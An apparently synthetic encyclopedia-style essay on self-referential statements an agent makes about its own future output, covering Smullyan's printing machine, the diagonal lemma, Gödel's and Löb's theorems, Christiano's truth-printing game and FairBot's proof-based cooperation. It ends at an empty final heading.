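# Self-referential statements about an agent's own future outputs

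## The agent, its record and the dilemma

A self-referential statement about future output is one that a speaker, or a program that produces text, makes about what it will itself say or write. "I will mention the weather before I finish" is an everyday example. Most such statements are ordinary forecasts, but a few are partly about the event of making them, so making the statement can settle whether it is true. The philosopher Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, calls this effect interference. It is negative when giving an answer makes the answer wrong, and positive when a forecast brings about what it forecasts, as when an influential analyst's favourable prediction drives up the price of a stock. Logicians have studied the negative kind since 1931, when Kurt Gödel published a proof that relies on a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Decision theorists and philosophers of action encounter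 the same structure because an agent that decides what to write seems able to decide whether some of its own statements are true.

In the simplest case, the agent is a program that writes sentences one after another. Each sentence goes onto a permanent public list, the record, which the agent can also read. For every sentence S, the agent's language contains a sentence Out(S), which is true if S is on the record at any time, past or future, and false otherwise. Anyone who finds S on the record knows that Out(S) is true, but failing to find S doesn't show that Out(S) is false, because the agent may still write S.

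A truthful agent never outputs a false sentence, so even an agent that writes nothing is truthful. A complete agent eventually outputs every true sentence of its language. The sentence "this sentence will never be on the record" casts doubt on whether any agent could be both.

### Smullyan's printing machine

Banning the word "this" would not prevent self-reference. Formal languages have no such pronoun, yet some can still express sentences that refer to themselves. The quickest way to see this is through a toy machine that the logician Raymond Smullyan described in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (1992). The blogger jao gives a compact account of it in *gödel's incompleteness illustrated* (2017).

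The machine prints strings of five symbols: P, N, ~ and the two brackets. Any finite string of these is an expression. The norm of an expression X is the expression X(X), so the norm of P is P(P). Only four kinds of expression count as sentences, and they have these meanings:

- P(X) means that X is printable.
- ~P(X) means that X is not printable.
- PN(X) means that the norm of X is printable.
- ~PN(X) means that the norm of X is not printable.

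The machine prints only true sentences. The sentence ~P(NN) is true because NN is not a sentence. P(P) means that the symbol P alone is printable, which is false because P alone is not a sentence either. The machine therefore never prints P(P). Since P(P) is the norm of P, ~PN(P) is true.

Putting ~PN between the brackets gives the sentence ~PN(~PN), which means that the norm of ~PN is not printable. The norm of ~PN is ~PN(~PN) itself, so the sentence is true exactly if the machine never prints it. If the machine printed it, it would be printing a falsehood, which it never does. So the machine never prints the sentence, and the sentence is true.

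The symbol N does the work of "this". Without it, a sentence could refer to itself only by containing itself between its own brackets, and no finite string is long enough to do that. With N, a short expression can stand for a longer one. The same device works in English. Smullyan (1957), in *Languages in which self reference is possible*, defined the norm of an English expression as the expression followed by its own quotation. On that definition, consider:

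> The record never contains the norm of "The record never contains the norm of".

There is no pronoun in it, and the thing it describes as missing from the record is the whole sentence.

"Printable" could mean that the machine is able to print something or that it will. *Use of Mathematical Logical Concepts in Quantum Mechanics* (Benioff, 2012), which adapts the machine to quantum systems, gives the second reading for the classical version, in which the machine prints every printable word sooner or later and never prints an unprintable one. On that reading, P(X) is the same claim as Out(X). The difference between the readings matters once the machine is an agent with options, because an agent may be able to write a sentence and never do so. Out(S) concerns only what the agent does.

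### The general construction

The diagonal lemma gives the same result without Smullyan's five symbols, for any formal theory F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Rudolf Carnap first isolated the lemma in 1934, according to *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi, 2023). Every formula is given a code number, written ⌜A⌝ for the formula A, so that formulas about numbers can serve as formulas about formulas. The lemma states that for any formula A(x) with one free variable, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* substitutes a formula's own number into that formula. Let Sub(x, y, z) mean that z is the number of the formula that results from putting the numeral for y into formula number x. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such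 that A(y) and Sub(x, x, y)", let k be its number, and let D be the result of putting the numeral for k into B(x). Then D holds exactly if A is true of the number of the formula that results from putting the numeral for k into formula number k, and that formula is D.

Applying this to "x is never on the record" gives the self-denying sentence G, for which G ↔ ¬Out(G). Applying it to "x is on the record at some time" gives the self-affirming sentence H, for which H ↔ Out(H). In Smullyan's notation, G is ~PN(~PN) and H is PN(PN).

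The lemma gives only an equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably share a truth value but not a meaning, and that talk of a sentence which "says of itself" something suggests too much. An equivalence is enough for the dilemma, but it has to be true, and a theory can prove a false one. Lajevardi and Salehi construct an example. They start with a consistent theory T that proves some false sentence φ, and apply the lemma to the formula "φ if and only if x is not provable in T". T proves that the resulting sentence ψ is equivalent to its own unprovability. But because φ is false, ψ is actually equivalent to its own provability, and since ψ is unprovable, it is false. An agent with false views about its own language could misjudge G in the same way. In the case of the record, G ↔ ¬Out(G) holds by stipulation, as it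 does for Smullyan's machine, where the meanings of the symbols make it true.

### The four cases

The agent either outputs G at some time or never does, and likewise for H.

| Sentence | The agent outputs it | The agent never outputs it |
|---|---|---|
| G (self-denying) | G is false, and the record contains a falsehood | G is true, and the record lacks a truth |
| H (self-affirming) | H is true, and the record contains it | H is false, and the record lacks no truth on its account |

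Suppose the agent writes G. G is true only if it never appears on the record, so writing it makes it false. The agent cannot withdraw the entry, so it has permanently failed to be truthful. If the agent never writes G, then G is true but missing from the record. The Universe of Discourse's *World's shortest explanation of Gödel's theorem* (2009) draws the general conclusion that no printing machine can print every true statement without also printing a false one.

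A truthful agent cannot output ¬G either. ¬G is true only if G is on the record, and a truthful agent keeps G off the record. A complete agent ends up with both G and ¬G on its record. If G were true, the agent would have to output it, which would make it false. So G is false, which means that the agent has output it. But then ¬G is true, so the agent must output that too.

H does not constrain the agent in this way. If the agent ever writes H, H is true. If it never writes H, H is false, and the agent can truthfully write ¬H. The agent can be truthful either way, and the definition of H does not determine which it does. A formal theory lacks this freedom because, by Löb's theorem, if a theory with enough arithmetic proves that a sentence is equivalent to that sentence's provability in the theory, it also proves the sentence.

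The comparison with Gödel's theorem needs some care, because an agent can choose what it writes, while the axioms and rules of a formal theory determine what it proves. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability in a theory F. If F proved the sentence, F would also prove that the sentence is provable, and from this and the equivalence F would prove the sentence's negation. A consistent F therefore cannot prove it. An agent can write G whenever it likes, although G would then be false. A truthful agent keeps G off its record because its policy is to write only truths.

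### Why this is not the Liar

The Liar is a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". If L is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Liar Paradox*). So if every sentence is either true or not true, L is both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, experts have not agreed on a solution in 2,300 years. Removing the word "this" does not avoid the paradox either. Smullyan credits W. V. Quine with a version that has no pronoun: "Yields falsehood when appended to its quotation" yields falsehood when appended to its quotation.

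G is like the Liar with "true" replaced by "on the record", which removes the contradiction. We can determine whether a string is on a list without first asking whether it is true. The answer then fixes the truth value of G, and no further step reverses it. Every cell of the table describes a possible history, including one in which the agent has written something false and another in which it has left something true unwritten.

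The contradiction returns only if we also assume that the agent outputs all truths and nothing else. Then Out(S) has the same truth value as S for every S, so G is equivalent to ¬G. The Liar's reasoning therefore proves that no such agent exists. In *An Impossible Machine*, Bogomolny makes the argument with the sentence "This machine will not say that this sentence is true" and concludes that no machine could tell, for every statement, whether it is true or false. An agent must therefore lack truthfulness or completeness, and logic does not determine which.

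### A forced answer

The agent with a record can always write nothing. Ismael describes a computer that seems to lack this option. Its builders load it with all the physical facts they can gather, and it is supposed to display the answer to any factual question. Someone asks whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", because "no" is what it displayed. If it displays "yes", the correct answer was "no". A blank screen avoids the error, but the correct answer is then "no", and the computer has left it out, just as the agent leaves out a truth by writing nothing.

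Ismael makes a strong case that the question has a right answer. It concerns an ordinary physical fact, what will appear on a certain screen. Any other computer could answer it truthfully, and so could the same computer at another time. Other facts also depend on what the screen shows. A camera may record it, a person may read it and tell others, and the current in the circuits differs with the word displayed. If the claim about the screen has no truth value, it is hard to see how claims about the recording, the report and the current could have one. The argument applies at least as strongly to G, because the record is public and anyone can check whether G is on it.

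Bogomolny discusses a question closely related to Ismael's, also from Smullyan: "Is no your answer to this question?" One of his readers, Terry Wight, proposed answering it with "My answer is 'no'", which is neither a bare "yes" nor a bare "no". Whether this succeeds depends on what the reply counts as. It is a true report if it counts as an answer of "no", but false if it counts as a third answer, because then "no" was not the answer given.

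With the record there is no such doubt about scoring, because the record is a list of strings. A version of Wight's manoeuvre does work there. In Smullyan's notation, ~P(~PN(~PN)) and ~PN(~PN) are different strings, but both mean that the machine never prints ~PN(~PN). Printing the longer string does not make it false. So a truthful agent can report that G will never be on the record, provided that it words the report differently and never takes the short step from there to writing G itself.

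### A deadline

Suppose the sentence has a time limit, as in "this sentence is not on the record by noon". It is false if the agent writes it at eleven, but true if the agent waits until noon has passed. The agent can then truthfully write it at five past twelve, since an entry made after noon does not put the sentence on the record by noon. The entry is made about an hour later, but the record ends up missing nothing. Another of Bogomolny's readers, Aggelos Andreou, described a machine that behaves this way when it faces a sentence about what it will not say within the next hour. The machine waits until the hour is up and then pronounces the sentence true.

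Andreou also concluded that the sentence is neither true nor false until the hour has passed, and that anyone who calls it true before then, even the machine's builder, is only predicting. The example does not establish this substantial claim about statements concerning the future, because the agent should wait until noon whether or not the claim is correct. If the sentence already has a truth value at eleven, the agent has a truth that it must hold back until noon, and otherwise there is no truth yet to write.

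The self-affirming sentence "This sentence is on the record by noon" works the opposite way. A truthful agent can put it on the record until noon but never after, because if the agent misses the deadline, the sentence stays false.

A deadline helps because the agent can safely write the statement once the deadline has passed. The original G covers the whole life of the record, so there is never a time when the agent can safely write it. Shutting the agent down does not change this. If it stops for good at midnight without having written G, everyone else can be certain from then on that G is true, but the agent can no longer write anything.

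### A second agent

Somebody else can write G while the first agent is still running. *some thoughts on ai philosophy and safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a game in which a program has to print as many true statements as it can without printing a false one. One participant points out that the game has no best strategy. For any program A that prints only truths, there is a program A′ that prints everything A prints plus the statement "A doesn't print this statement". That statement is true, so A′ prints one more truth than A. Another participant replies that this is of little use to A, which would make the statement false by printing it.

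A′ too has its own self-denying sentence, about what A′ never prints, which a third program could print but A′ could not. Formal theories behave in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence is unprovable only relative to a particular system, and adding it as an axiom always makes it provable, but the enlarged system is also incomplete. Likewise, G is a sentence that one particular agent cannot truthfully output, although another agent could.

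The second agent needs its own record. If A and A′ wrote on one shared list, and G were about that list rather than about A's contributions to it, then A′ would falsify G by writing it, just as A would. With separate records, A can read G on the record of A′ and see that it is true, but if A copied it, both copies would be false.

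## Leaving a true sentence unsaid

The simplest response to the dilemma is to leave G off the record permanently and accept that the record will lack a truth. This response suits the game described in computer scientist Paul Christiano's post *Confronting Incompleteness*, in which a program tries to print as many true statements as possible and nothing false. A program that is unsure of a statement should leave it out, because an omission means only one fewer statement, while an error breaks the rules.

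An agent that leaves out G omits a truth, but it could not have put that truth on the record, because writing G would make G false. Similarly, "I am not speaking" is true of a person sitting in silence until they say it aloud, and nobody would call them dishonest or ignorant for not saying it.

### No best strategy

A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the game has no best strategy, because the program A′ prints one more truth than A. The participant thought one could hope only for a fairly good strategy, and asked whether Christiano had one better than printing all the consequences of some formal system. Christiano replied by asking what A itself should do. If A is an emulation of the participant's own brain, it can't print the extra statement that A′ prints.

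Both are right, but about different choices. A designer who has not yet chosen a program to run can always find a better one than A, so the designer has no best option, just as there is no largest whole number. Once A is running, it cannot turn into A′, so the existence of A′ does not show that A plays badly by leaving out G.

### Reporting the omission

The agent can still report G's absence in different words. Consider three sentences:

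1. G ↔ ¬Out(G)
2. ¬Out(G)
3. G

Line 1 is true by stipulation, and line 2 is true if the agent never writes G. Line 3 follows from them by elementary logic. Yet a truthful agent can write lines 1 and 2 but not line 3, because writing line 3 would make both line 2 and line 3 false. The inference is still valid, because line 3 is true whenever lines 1 and 2 are both true.

The obstacle is the wording of G, not its content. The agent can write "G and G", which is true in exactly the same circumstances as G but is a different string. It must then not take the trivial step of inferring G from it.

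A stronger sentence also rules out rewording. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "K does not follow from what is on the record", where a sentence follows if it can be derived from the entries using F, a formal theory of arithmetic. Such a sentence exists by the diagonal lemma. Suppose that everything on the record is true and that F proves only truths. If K followed from the record, K would be true, and then it would not follow. So K does not follow, which makes it true. A truthful agent therefore can't write K, any paraphrase that F proves equivalent to it, or any set of premises from which K can be derived using F.

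Withholding is still the right policy for K, since writing it would make it false. But the claim that withholding loses nothing is weaker for K than for G. The agent can leave out G and convey the same information in other words. With K, readers can reach the truth only if they add a premise of their own, such as that everything on the record is true. The agent can't supply even a small part of that premise. If it wrote "if K follows from my record, then K is true", K would follow in a few steps. Löb's theorem shows that the same obstacle arises for other sentences.

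### Why good play is not closed under inference

Christiano concluded from cases like these that a good player's outputs are not closed under inference. A set of sentences is closed under inference if it contains every logical consequence of its members, as the set of theorems of a formal theory does. He guessed that most mathematicians would expect a good player's outputs to be closed, and he had shared that intuition until he thought about the game.

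The three lines about G support him. If a truthful agent's record is closed and contains line 1, it can't also contain line 2, because closure would then require line 3. The agent has to stay silent about the absence of G only because its record must stay closed, so an agent that gives up closure can report that absence.

Christiano's own example is Con(A), the statement that a program A is consistent, meaning that it never outputs both S and not-S for any S. Con(A) is true for every truthful program A, because one of S and not-S is always false, so a truthful A can print it. But according to Christiano, A can't then print everything that follows from Con(A).

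G can follow from sentences that A prints. Suppose A regularly checks its record and, whenever an entry is false because it is in the record, adds the entry's negation. If G ever appeared, A would find it and add ¬G. Con(A) rules out a record that contains both, so G never appears and is therefore true. A can print Con(A) and a description of its checking rule, but it has to stop before printing G.

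### Where Gödel's second theorem comes in

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the result of carrying out a similar argument inside a formal theory. It states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, provided that a computer can check the theory's proofs. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives it from Gödel's sentence, which F proves equivalent to its own unprovability in F. In outline:

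1. If F proved Gödel's sentence, F would also prove its negation, so F would be inconsistent.
2. If F is strong enough, it can carry out the argument for step 1 itself. F then proves "if F is consistent, Gödel's sentence is not provable".
3. Suppose F also proves that F is consistent. Then F proves that Gödel's sentence is not provable, and by the equivalence it proves the sentence.
4. By step 1, F is inconsistent.

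Step 2 relies on three conditions. First, if F proves a sentence, F must also prove that the sentence is provable. Second, F must prove that R is provable whenever S and "if S, then R" are both provable. Third, F must prove that whenever a sentence is provable, its provability is also provable. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, meets all three.

Now suppose that A prints every consequence of F plus Con(A), and that F proves that A does this. If F plus Con(A) were inconsistent, A would print some S along with not-S, which Con(A) rules out. F plus Con(A) therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent. A then prints every sentence in the language, including the false ones. *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, describes a program with this structure. The program outputs axioms one after another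 and, if a certain computation halts, adds the axiom that its own list is consistent. If it ever does so, the resulting theory is inconsistent.

Christiano's claim fails without the condition that F proves that A prints every consequence. Suppose a program lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic but skips any theorem that contradicts an earlier entry. Peano arithmetic proves that this program never prints both S and not-S, because the program checks for contradictions. Con(A) is therefore a theorem, and the program prints it. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the program never skips anything, so its record contains all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and is closed.

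This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because Peano arithmetic does not prove that the program prints every theorem. If it did, Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency. So an agent can print Con(A) and everything that follows from it, as long as the agent does not also claim that its filter will never reject a theorem. This agent must also stay silent about G. Peano arithmetic proves line 1 for this agent, so the agent can't print ¬Out(G) without also printing G.

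### Printing a whole formal system

If A may print Con(A), one participant asked, why not add Con(A) to the axioms and let A print everything that follows from the larger system? That seems better than printing one extra statement and drawing no consequences from it.

This is good advice when the added statement is about the system that A started with. If F proves only truths, then so does F plus the statement that F is consistent, and the step can be repeated. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the resulting series for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. One adds the statement that ZFC is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one combines all these theories and begins again, continuing through the infinite ordinals until the language of ZFC can no longer express the combined theory. Vladimir Nesov,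 another participant, observed that an ordinary theory can include an infinite sequence of consistency statements, so an agent can have them without an unusual kind of output.

But each statement in the series is about an earlier theory, whereas Con(A) is about everything A ever prints, including whatever it prints because of Con(A). If A provably prints every consequence of its axioms, adding Con(A) makes the axioms inconsistent, as Aaronson's program illustrates.

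Printing a whole formal system can do harm, because some systems have theorems about the record. For example, a system that proves lines 1 and 2 also proves G, and G is harmful to print. A more general argument for printing whole systems is that an agent probably prints a statement because it follows from some formal system, so printing the system's other theorems seems harmless. The premise may well be right, but the conclusion is false for systems that prove G.

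Closure also makes mistakes more damaging, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, imagines a colleague who once asserted that 91 is prime and later that it is not. The first assertion implies that 91 or 4 is prime, and together with the second it implies that 4 is prime. Nobody would normally hold the colleague to that conclusion. Likewise, an agent that prints only selected statements can contradict itself once and have only one false statement on its record. If it printed every consequence of its statements, it would print every sentence of its language.

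The agent may not gain much by giving up closure. One critic pointed out that Gödel's theorems apply to any theory whose axioms a program can list, so an agent can't escape them by withholding sentences. The critic also saw no reason to expect such an agent to produce anything much stronger than existing axiom systems. Replacing proof with a looser standard would not help either. Aaronson points out in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* that the incompleteness theorem applies to any method that never establishes falsehoods and whose results a computer can check, which includes "heuristic explanations" as well as proofs.

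Christiano used the game to test his intuitions about what an agent should believe, so his claim does not depend on a large gain. The examples show that an agent can make true statements about its own record that it would have to omit if it insisted on closure, but they give no reason to expect a new source of mathematical knowledge.

### Truths that an agent knows and withholds

Nesov asked which true statements about itself an agent can produce if it decides which statements to withhold, for how long and under what conditions, even when it knows they are true. The agent should withhold the sentence about noon for a limited time and G forever.

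Other cases depend on facts that the agent may not know. Let P be an unsettled mathematical conjecture, and let M be a sentence equivalent to "if P is true, then M is never on the record". If P is false, M is true whatever the agent writes. If P is true, M behaves exactly like G. A truthful agent that can't tell whether P is true has to leave M out. If someone later refutes P, the agent can write M, but if someone proves P, it must never write M. If P is false and nobody ever finds out, the agent permanently withholds a true sentence that it could safely have written.

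Nesov also suggested that an agent sometimes says nothing about itself because it does not yet know the answer. He described an agent whose theory grows as it acts. Before a decision, the theory does not imply what the agent will do, so the agent is not hiding a truth by staying silent. After the decision, the agent observes what it did and adds this as a new axiom. The "chicken rule" enforces this ignorance by keeping the agent from proving what it will do. Nesov accepted that a stronger theory could predict all the agent's decisions from the start, but he thought weaker theories were a better model of how the agent itself decides.

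G does not fit this model well. What the agent writes tomorrow will be observable tomorrow, but the agent cannot observe at any time while it is running that G will never appear. If it knows that G is true, it knows this from its policy.

### Lucas and Whiteley

In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. A machine that proves theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system. If the system is consistent, there is a sentence that it can't prove. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that this sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no such machine could be a complete model of a mind.

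In this argument, the person is to the machine as A′ is to A. A′ can print a truth that A can't, although A′ is also a program. So Lucas's ability to assert what a given machine can't doesn't prove that he is not a machine.

C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in a 1962 reply to Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, either the sentence is false or he is being inconsistent. Anyone else can assert it consistently, and so can a machine, so by the standard Lucas applied to machines, the machine has an ability that he lacks.

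Lucas's defenders can object that the two cases differ, because Gödel's sentence is a precise statement of arithmetic, whereas it is unclear what counts as asserting something, or as doing so consistently. This objection does not apply to G, which is only about whether a string is on a list. If Lucas kept a record of his own, there would be a sentence saying that it never appears in that record. Lucas could not truthfully write that sentence in his record, but a simple program could truthfully write it elsewhere.

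Lucas can still follow the reasoning and know that Whiteley's sentence is true without asserting it, and he can tell people that Whiteley is right about him. The same applies to a program that reasons privately and chooses what to print. If G is missing from its record, the program may still have understood G. A formal theory is different, because it has no counterpart to knowing a sentence without proving it.

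This defence works only if the agent can know things that it does not output. If Lucas believes the sentence "Lucas never believes this sentence", it is false. If he never believes it, it is true and he does not know it. Keeping quiet makes no difference, because the sentence is about belief, not speech. Similarly, an agent whose knowledge consists only of what follows from its record can't know K as long as the record is truthful.

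Lucas's argument also requires someone to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel was more cautious in a 1951 lecture. According to Charlesworth, Gödel argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no humanly conceivable proof could settle. He reasoned that nobody can consistently claim both to perceive with certainty that all the axioms in a definite set are correct and to believe that they contain all of mathematics. Someone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which the axioms do not prove.

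Even this weaker conclusion assumes that human reasoning is perfectly consistent. Charlesworth quotes ten passages by critics who doubt this assumption or related ones about human infallibility. Martin Davis, for instance, notes that Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cite Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which was widely accepted in 1879 before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890.

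To know that G is true, an agent only has to establish that it will never write one particular string. This is much less than establishing that everything it has written or will write is consistent, and the agent may be right about the string even if it has made mistakes elsewhere.

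## Löb's theorem for an agent that reads its own record

A truthful agent can write that G will never be on its record, as long as it stops before writing G itself. An agent that outputs everything it can infer has no way to stop there. Suppose that such an agent also trusts its own output about G, so that it accepts "if I output G, then G". With → for "if … then", its reasoning takes four lines:

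1. G ↔ ¬Out(G)
2. Out(G) → G
3. ¬Out(G)
4. G

Line 1 is true by stipulation, and line 2 is the agent's trust in itself. If G is on the record, then G is true, by line 2. But G is true only if it is not on the record, by line 1. So G can't be on the record, which is line 3, and line 4 follows from lines 1 and 3. The agent outputs whatever it infers, so it outputs G, which puts G on the record. G is therefore false, and so are lines 2 and 3.

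Line 2 is true of every truthful agent, because such an agent never outputs G. The line therefore looks harmless, but this agent makes it false by accepting it and drawing the conclusion.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that an agent's trouble vouching for its own output extends beyond peculiar sentences like G to ordinary subjects such as the weather. For any sentence S, if an agent of a certain kind outputs "if I output S, then S", it also outputs S.

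### What the agent knows about its record

The theorem is about agents whose outputs are closed under inference and who meet three further conditions:

- **Reporting.** Whenever the agent outputs S, it also outputs Out(S).
- **Known inference.** For all S and R, the agent outputs "if Out(S → R) and Out(S), then Out(R)".
- **Known reporting.** For every S, the agent outputs "if Out(S), then Out(Out(S))".

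One would expect reporting from an agent that reads its own record and writes down what it finds. Each report is a new entry that the agent must also report, so the process never ends. Known inference means that the agent can state that it completes its inferences, and known reporting means that it can state that it reports. An agent could report every entry out of habit without being able to state in advance that it will.

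These are the three conditions behind Gödel's second theorem, restated for a record. Logicians call them the derivability conditions.

### The proof

Suppose the agent outputs Out(S) → S. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C equivalent to "if C is ever on the record, then S". The agent can then output each line of the derivation below. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives essentially the same derivation for an operator that can stand for proof, knowledge or belief.

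1. Out(S) → S, by assumption.
2. C ↔ (Out(C) → S), by the diagonal lemma.
3. Out(C → (Out(C) → S)), from line 2 by reporting.
4. Out(C) → Out(Out(C) → S), from line 3 by known inference.
5. Out(C) → (Out(Out(C)) → Out(S)), from line 4 by known inference.
6. Out(C) → Out(Out(C)), by known reporting.
7. Out(C) → Out(S), from lines 5 and 6.
8. Out(C) → S, from lines 7 and 1.
9. C, from lines 8 and 2.
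10. Out(C), from line 9 by reporting.
11. S, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 3 to 7 show that if C were on the record, the agent would report this, combine the report with C and output S. The agent trusts its output of S, so if C were on the record, S would be true. This is line 8, and it is equivalent to C, so the agent has proved C and writes it on the record. S follows.

The only premise about S is the agent's trust. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the danger with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If a theory that meets the conditions of Löb's theorem proved the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, the theory would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

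Gödel's second theorem is a special case. If S is a contradiction, then Out(S) → S is equivalent to "I never output S". An agent that meets the conditions and outputs this statement therefore outputs the contradiction.

### Which assumption each escape gives up

If an agent withholds sentences, its outputs are no longer closed under inference. Suppose it has written Out(S) → S, but S is false and the agent never outputs S. Then C is equivalent to ¬Out(C), so C behaves exactly like G. The agent can truthfully write lines 2 and 8, but it must stop before line 9.

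Peano arithmetic satisfies closure and all three conditions but not trust. If it is consistent, it proves "if S is provable, then S" only when it also proves S. Smullyan called this kind of reasoner modest because it vouches only for beliefs it already holds.

An agent can also keep trust and closure while giving up one of the conditions. The program that filters contradictions out of its list of Peano arithmetic's theorems is an example. Peano arithmetic proves that this program never outputs 0 = 1, so it proves "if the program outputs 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem applied to the program, 0 = 1 would be on its record. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove both known inference and known reporting for this program, although both are true.

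Giving up all three conditions doesn't help with G, because the four-line argument uses only closure and trust. An agent that does so still writes a falsehood if it completes its inferences and accepts Out(G) → G.

### Henkin's question

The logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that, unlike Gödel's, is equivalent to its own provability. As with H, neither case leads to a contradiction, so it might seem that nothing settles whether a theory proves it.

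Löb answered with his theorem, as Ahrenbach recounts. If a theory proves that a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, it also proves one half of that equivalence, "if the sentence is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves the sentence itself, provided that the theory meets the derivability conditions.

H is the record's counterpart to Henkin's sentence. If an agent's outputs are exactly the theorems of a sufficiently strong theory F, and Out(S) is F's own formula for "S is provable in F", then the agent must output H. The agent's other outputs require this, although the definition of H alone would allow the agent either to output H or not.

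An agent that is free to withhold sentences can leave out H and truthfully write ¬H. But if S is H in the proof above, the agent must then leave out C too, because C is a second self-denying sentence when the agent never writes H. If the agent does write H, C is true and safe to write.

A sentence proved by Löb's theorem can be false if the theory that proves it has a false theorem. Lajevardi and Salehi show this with a version of their example that replaces "not provable" with "provable". Their theory, which has a false theorem, proves that a certain sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the sentence. But the equivalence is again false, and so is the sentence. H avoids this problem because its equivalence holds by stipulation.

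### Smullyan's reasoners

In a 1986 paper, Smullyan restated results such as Löb's theorem as facts about people who reason about their own beliefs. According to Ahrenbach, Smullyan saw a complete parallel between a logician who believes propositions and a system that proves them. On this reading, the theorem is about a reasoner who thinks that some belief would be self-fulfilling.

Imagine a singer who is sure that she will sing well tonight if she believes that she will. She also believes everything that follows from her beliefs, is aware of each belief she holds, and believes both of these things about herself. She considers the sentence "If I ever believe this sentence, I will sing well tonight". If she believed it, she would be aware of believing it, so she would conclude that she will sing well. Believing that, she would sing well. This reasoning proves the sentence, so she believes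 it and concludes that she will sing well.

She has learned nothing new about her voice. Her conclusion is correct if her original assumption about the power of belief was correct, but may be false otherwise. Real people don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, so the theorem does not predict that anyone who trusts in confidence will become confident. The theorem also describes a deduction, whereas someone who forms a self-fulfilling intention makes a decision.

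### Cooperation by proof

The same reasoning can help two programs that have no other way to trust each other. In Critch's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player gets more by defecting, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

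The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they move. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But the program defects against any opponent whose code differs from its own, even by a single comment.

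FairBot is less fragile. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only truths, because it then can't find a proof that a defecting opponent will cooperate.

FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is harder to predict. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. None of them at first gave the correct answer with a valid argument, and they usually guessed that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

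Both cooperate. Let p be the statement that both cooperate, and suppose for now that the searches have no length limit. If p is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and p is true. The proof system can carry out this argument, so it proves "if p is provable, then p". By Löb's theorem, it proves p, so both searches succeed. The statement p is much like H, since it is true exactly if it is provable, and Löb's theorem shows that it is both.

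Critch considers an objection from causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Suppose the two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so it seems that either could have gained by printing "defect". But a program that printed "defect" would have been a different program. Its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates and would have defected too, as FairBot does against any program that defects.

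### Searches with a limit

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch gave FairBot a budget of k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two FairBots with budget k both cooperate". Suppose that f(k) grows fast enough, and that a theory proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

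The required speed depends on the length of the steps in Löb's proof. Given a proof of S → R with a characters and a proof of S with b characters, one can prove R in a + b + c characters, where c is a constant. Known reporting takes more characters. If S has a proof of n characters, the theory needs a second proof, of up to E(n) characters, to show that the first exists, where E depends on the proof system.

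The argument covers all values of k at once, so applying it to one particular k adds little more than the digits of k to the proof. A budget of a million, for example, takes only 20 binary digits to write. The proofs about proofs therefore have lengths on the order of log k, and Critch's condition is that f(k) must eventually exceed E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. FairBot's budget, f(k) = k, easily meets this condition if E is linear, as Critch expected for practical proof systems.

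Critch proved that two programs can cooperate even if they are written differently. They do so if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and if each searches further when its opponent's code is longer. Both search budgets must also exceed a threshold, which the theorem does not specify.

### A concrete system and its open cases

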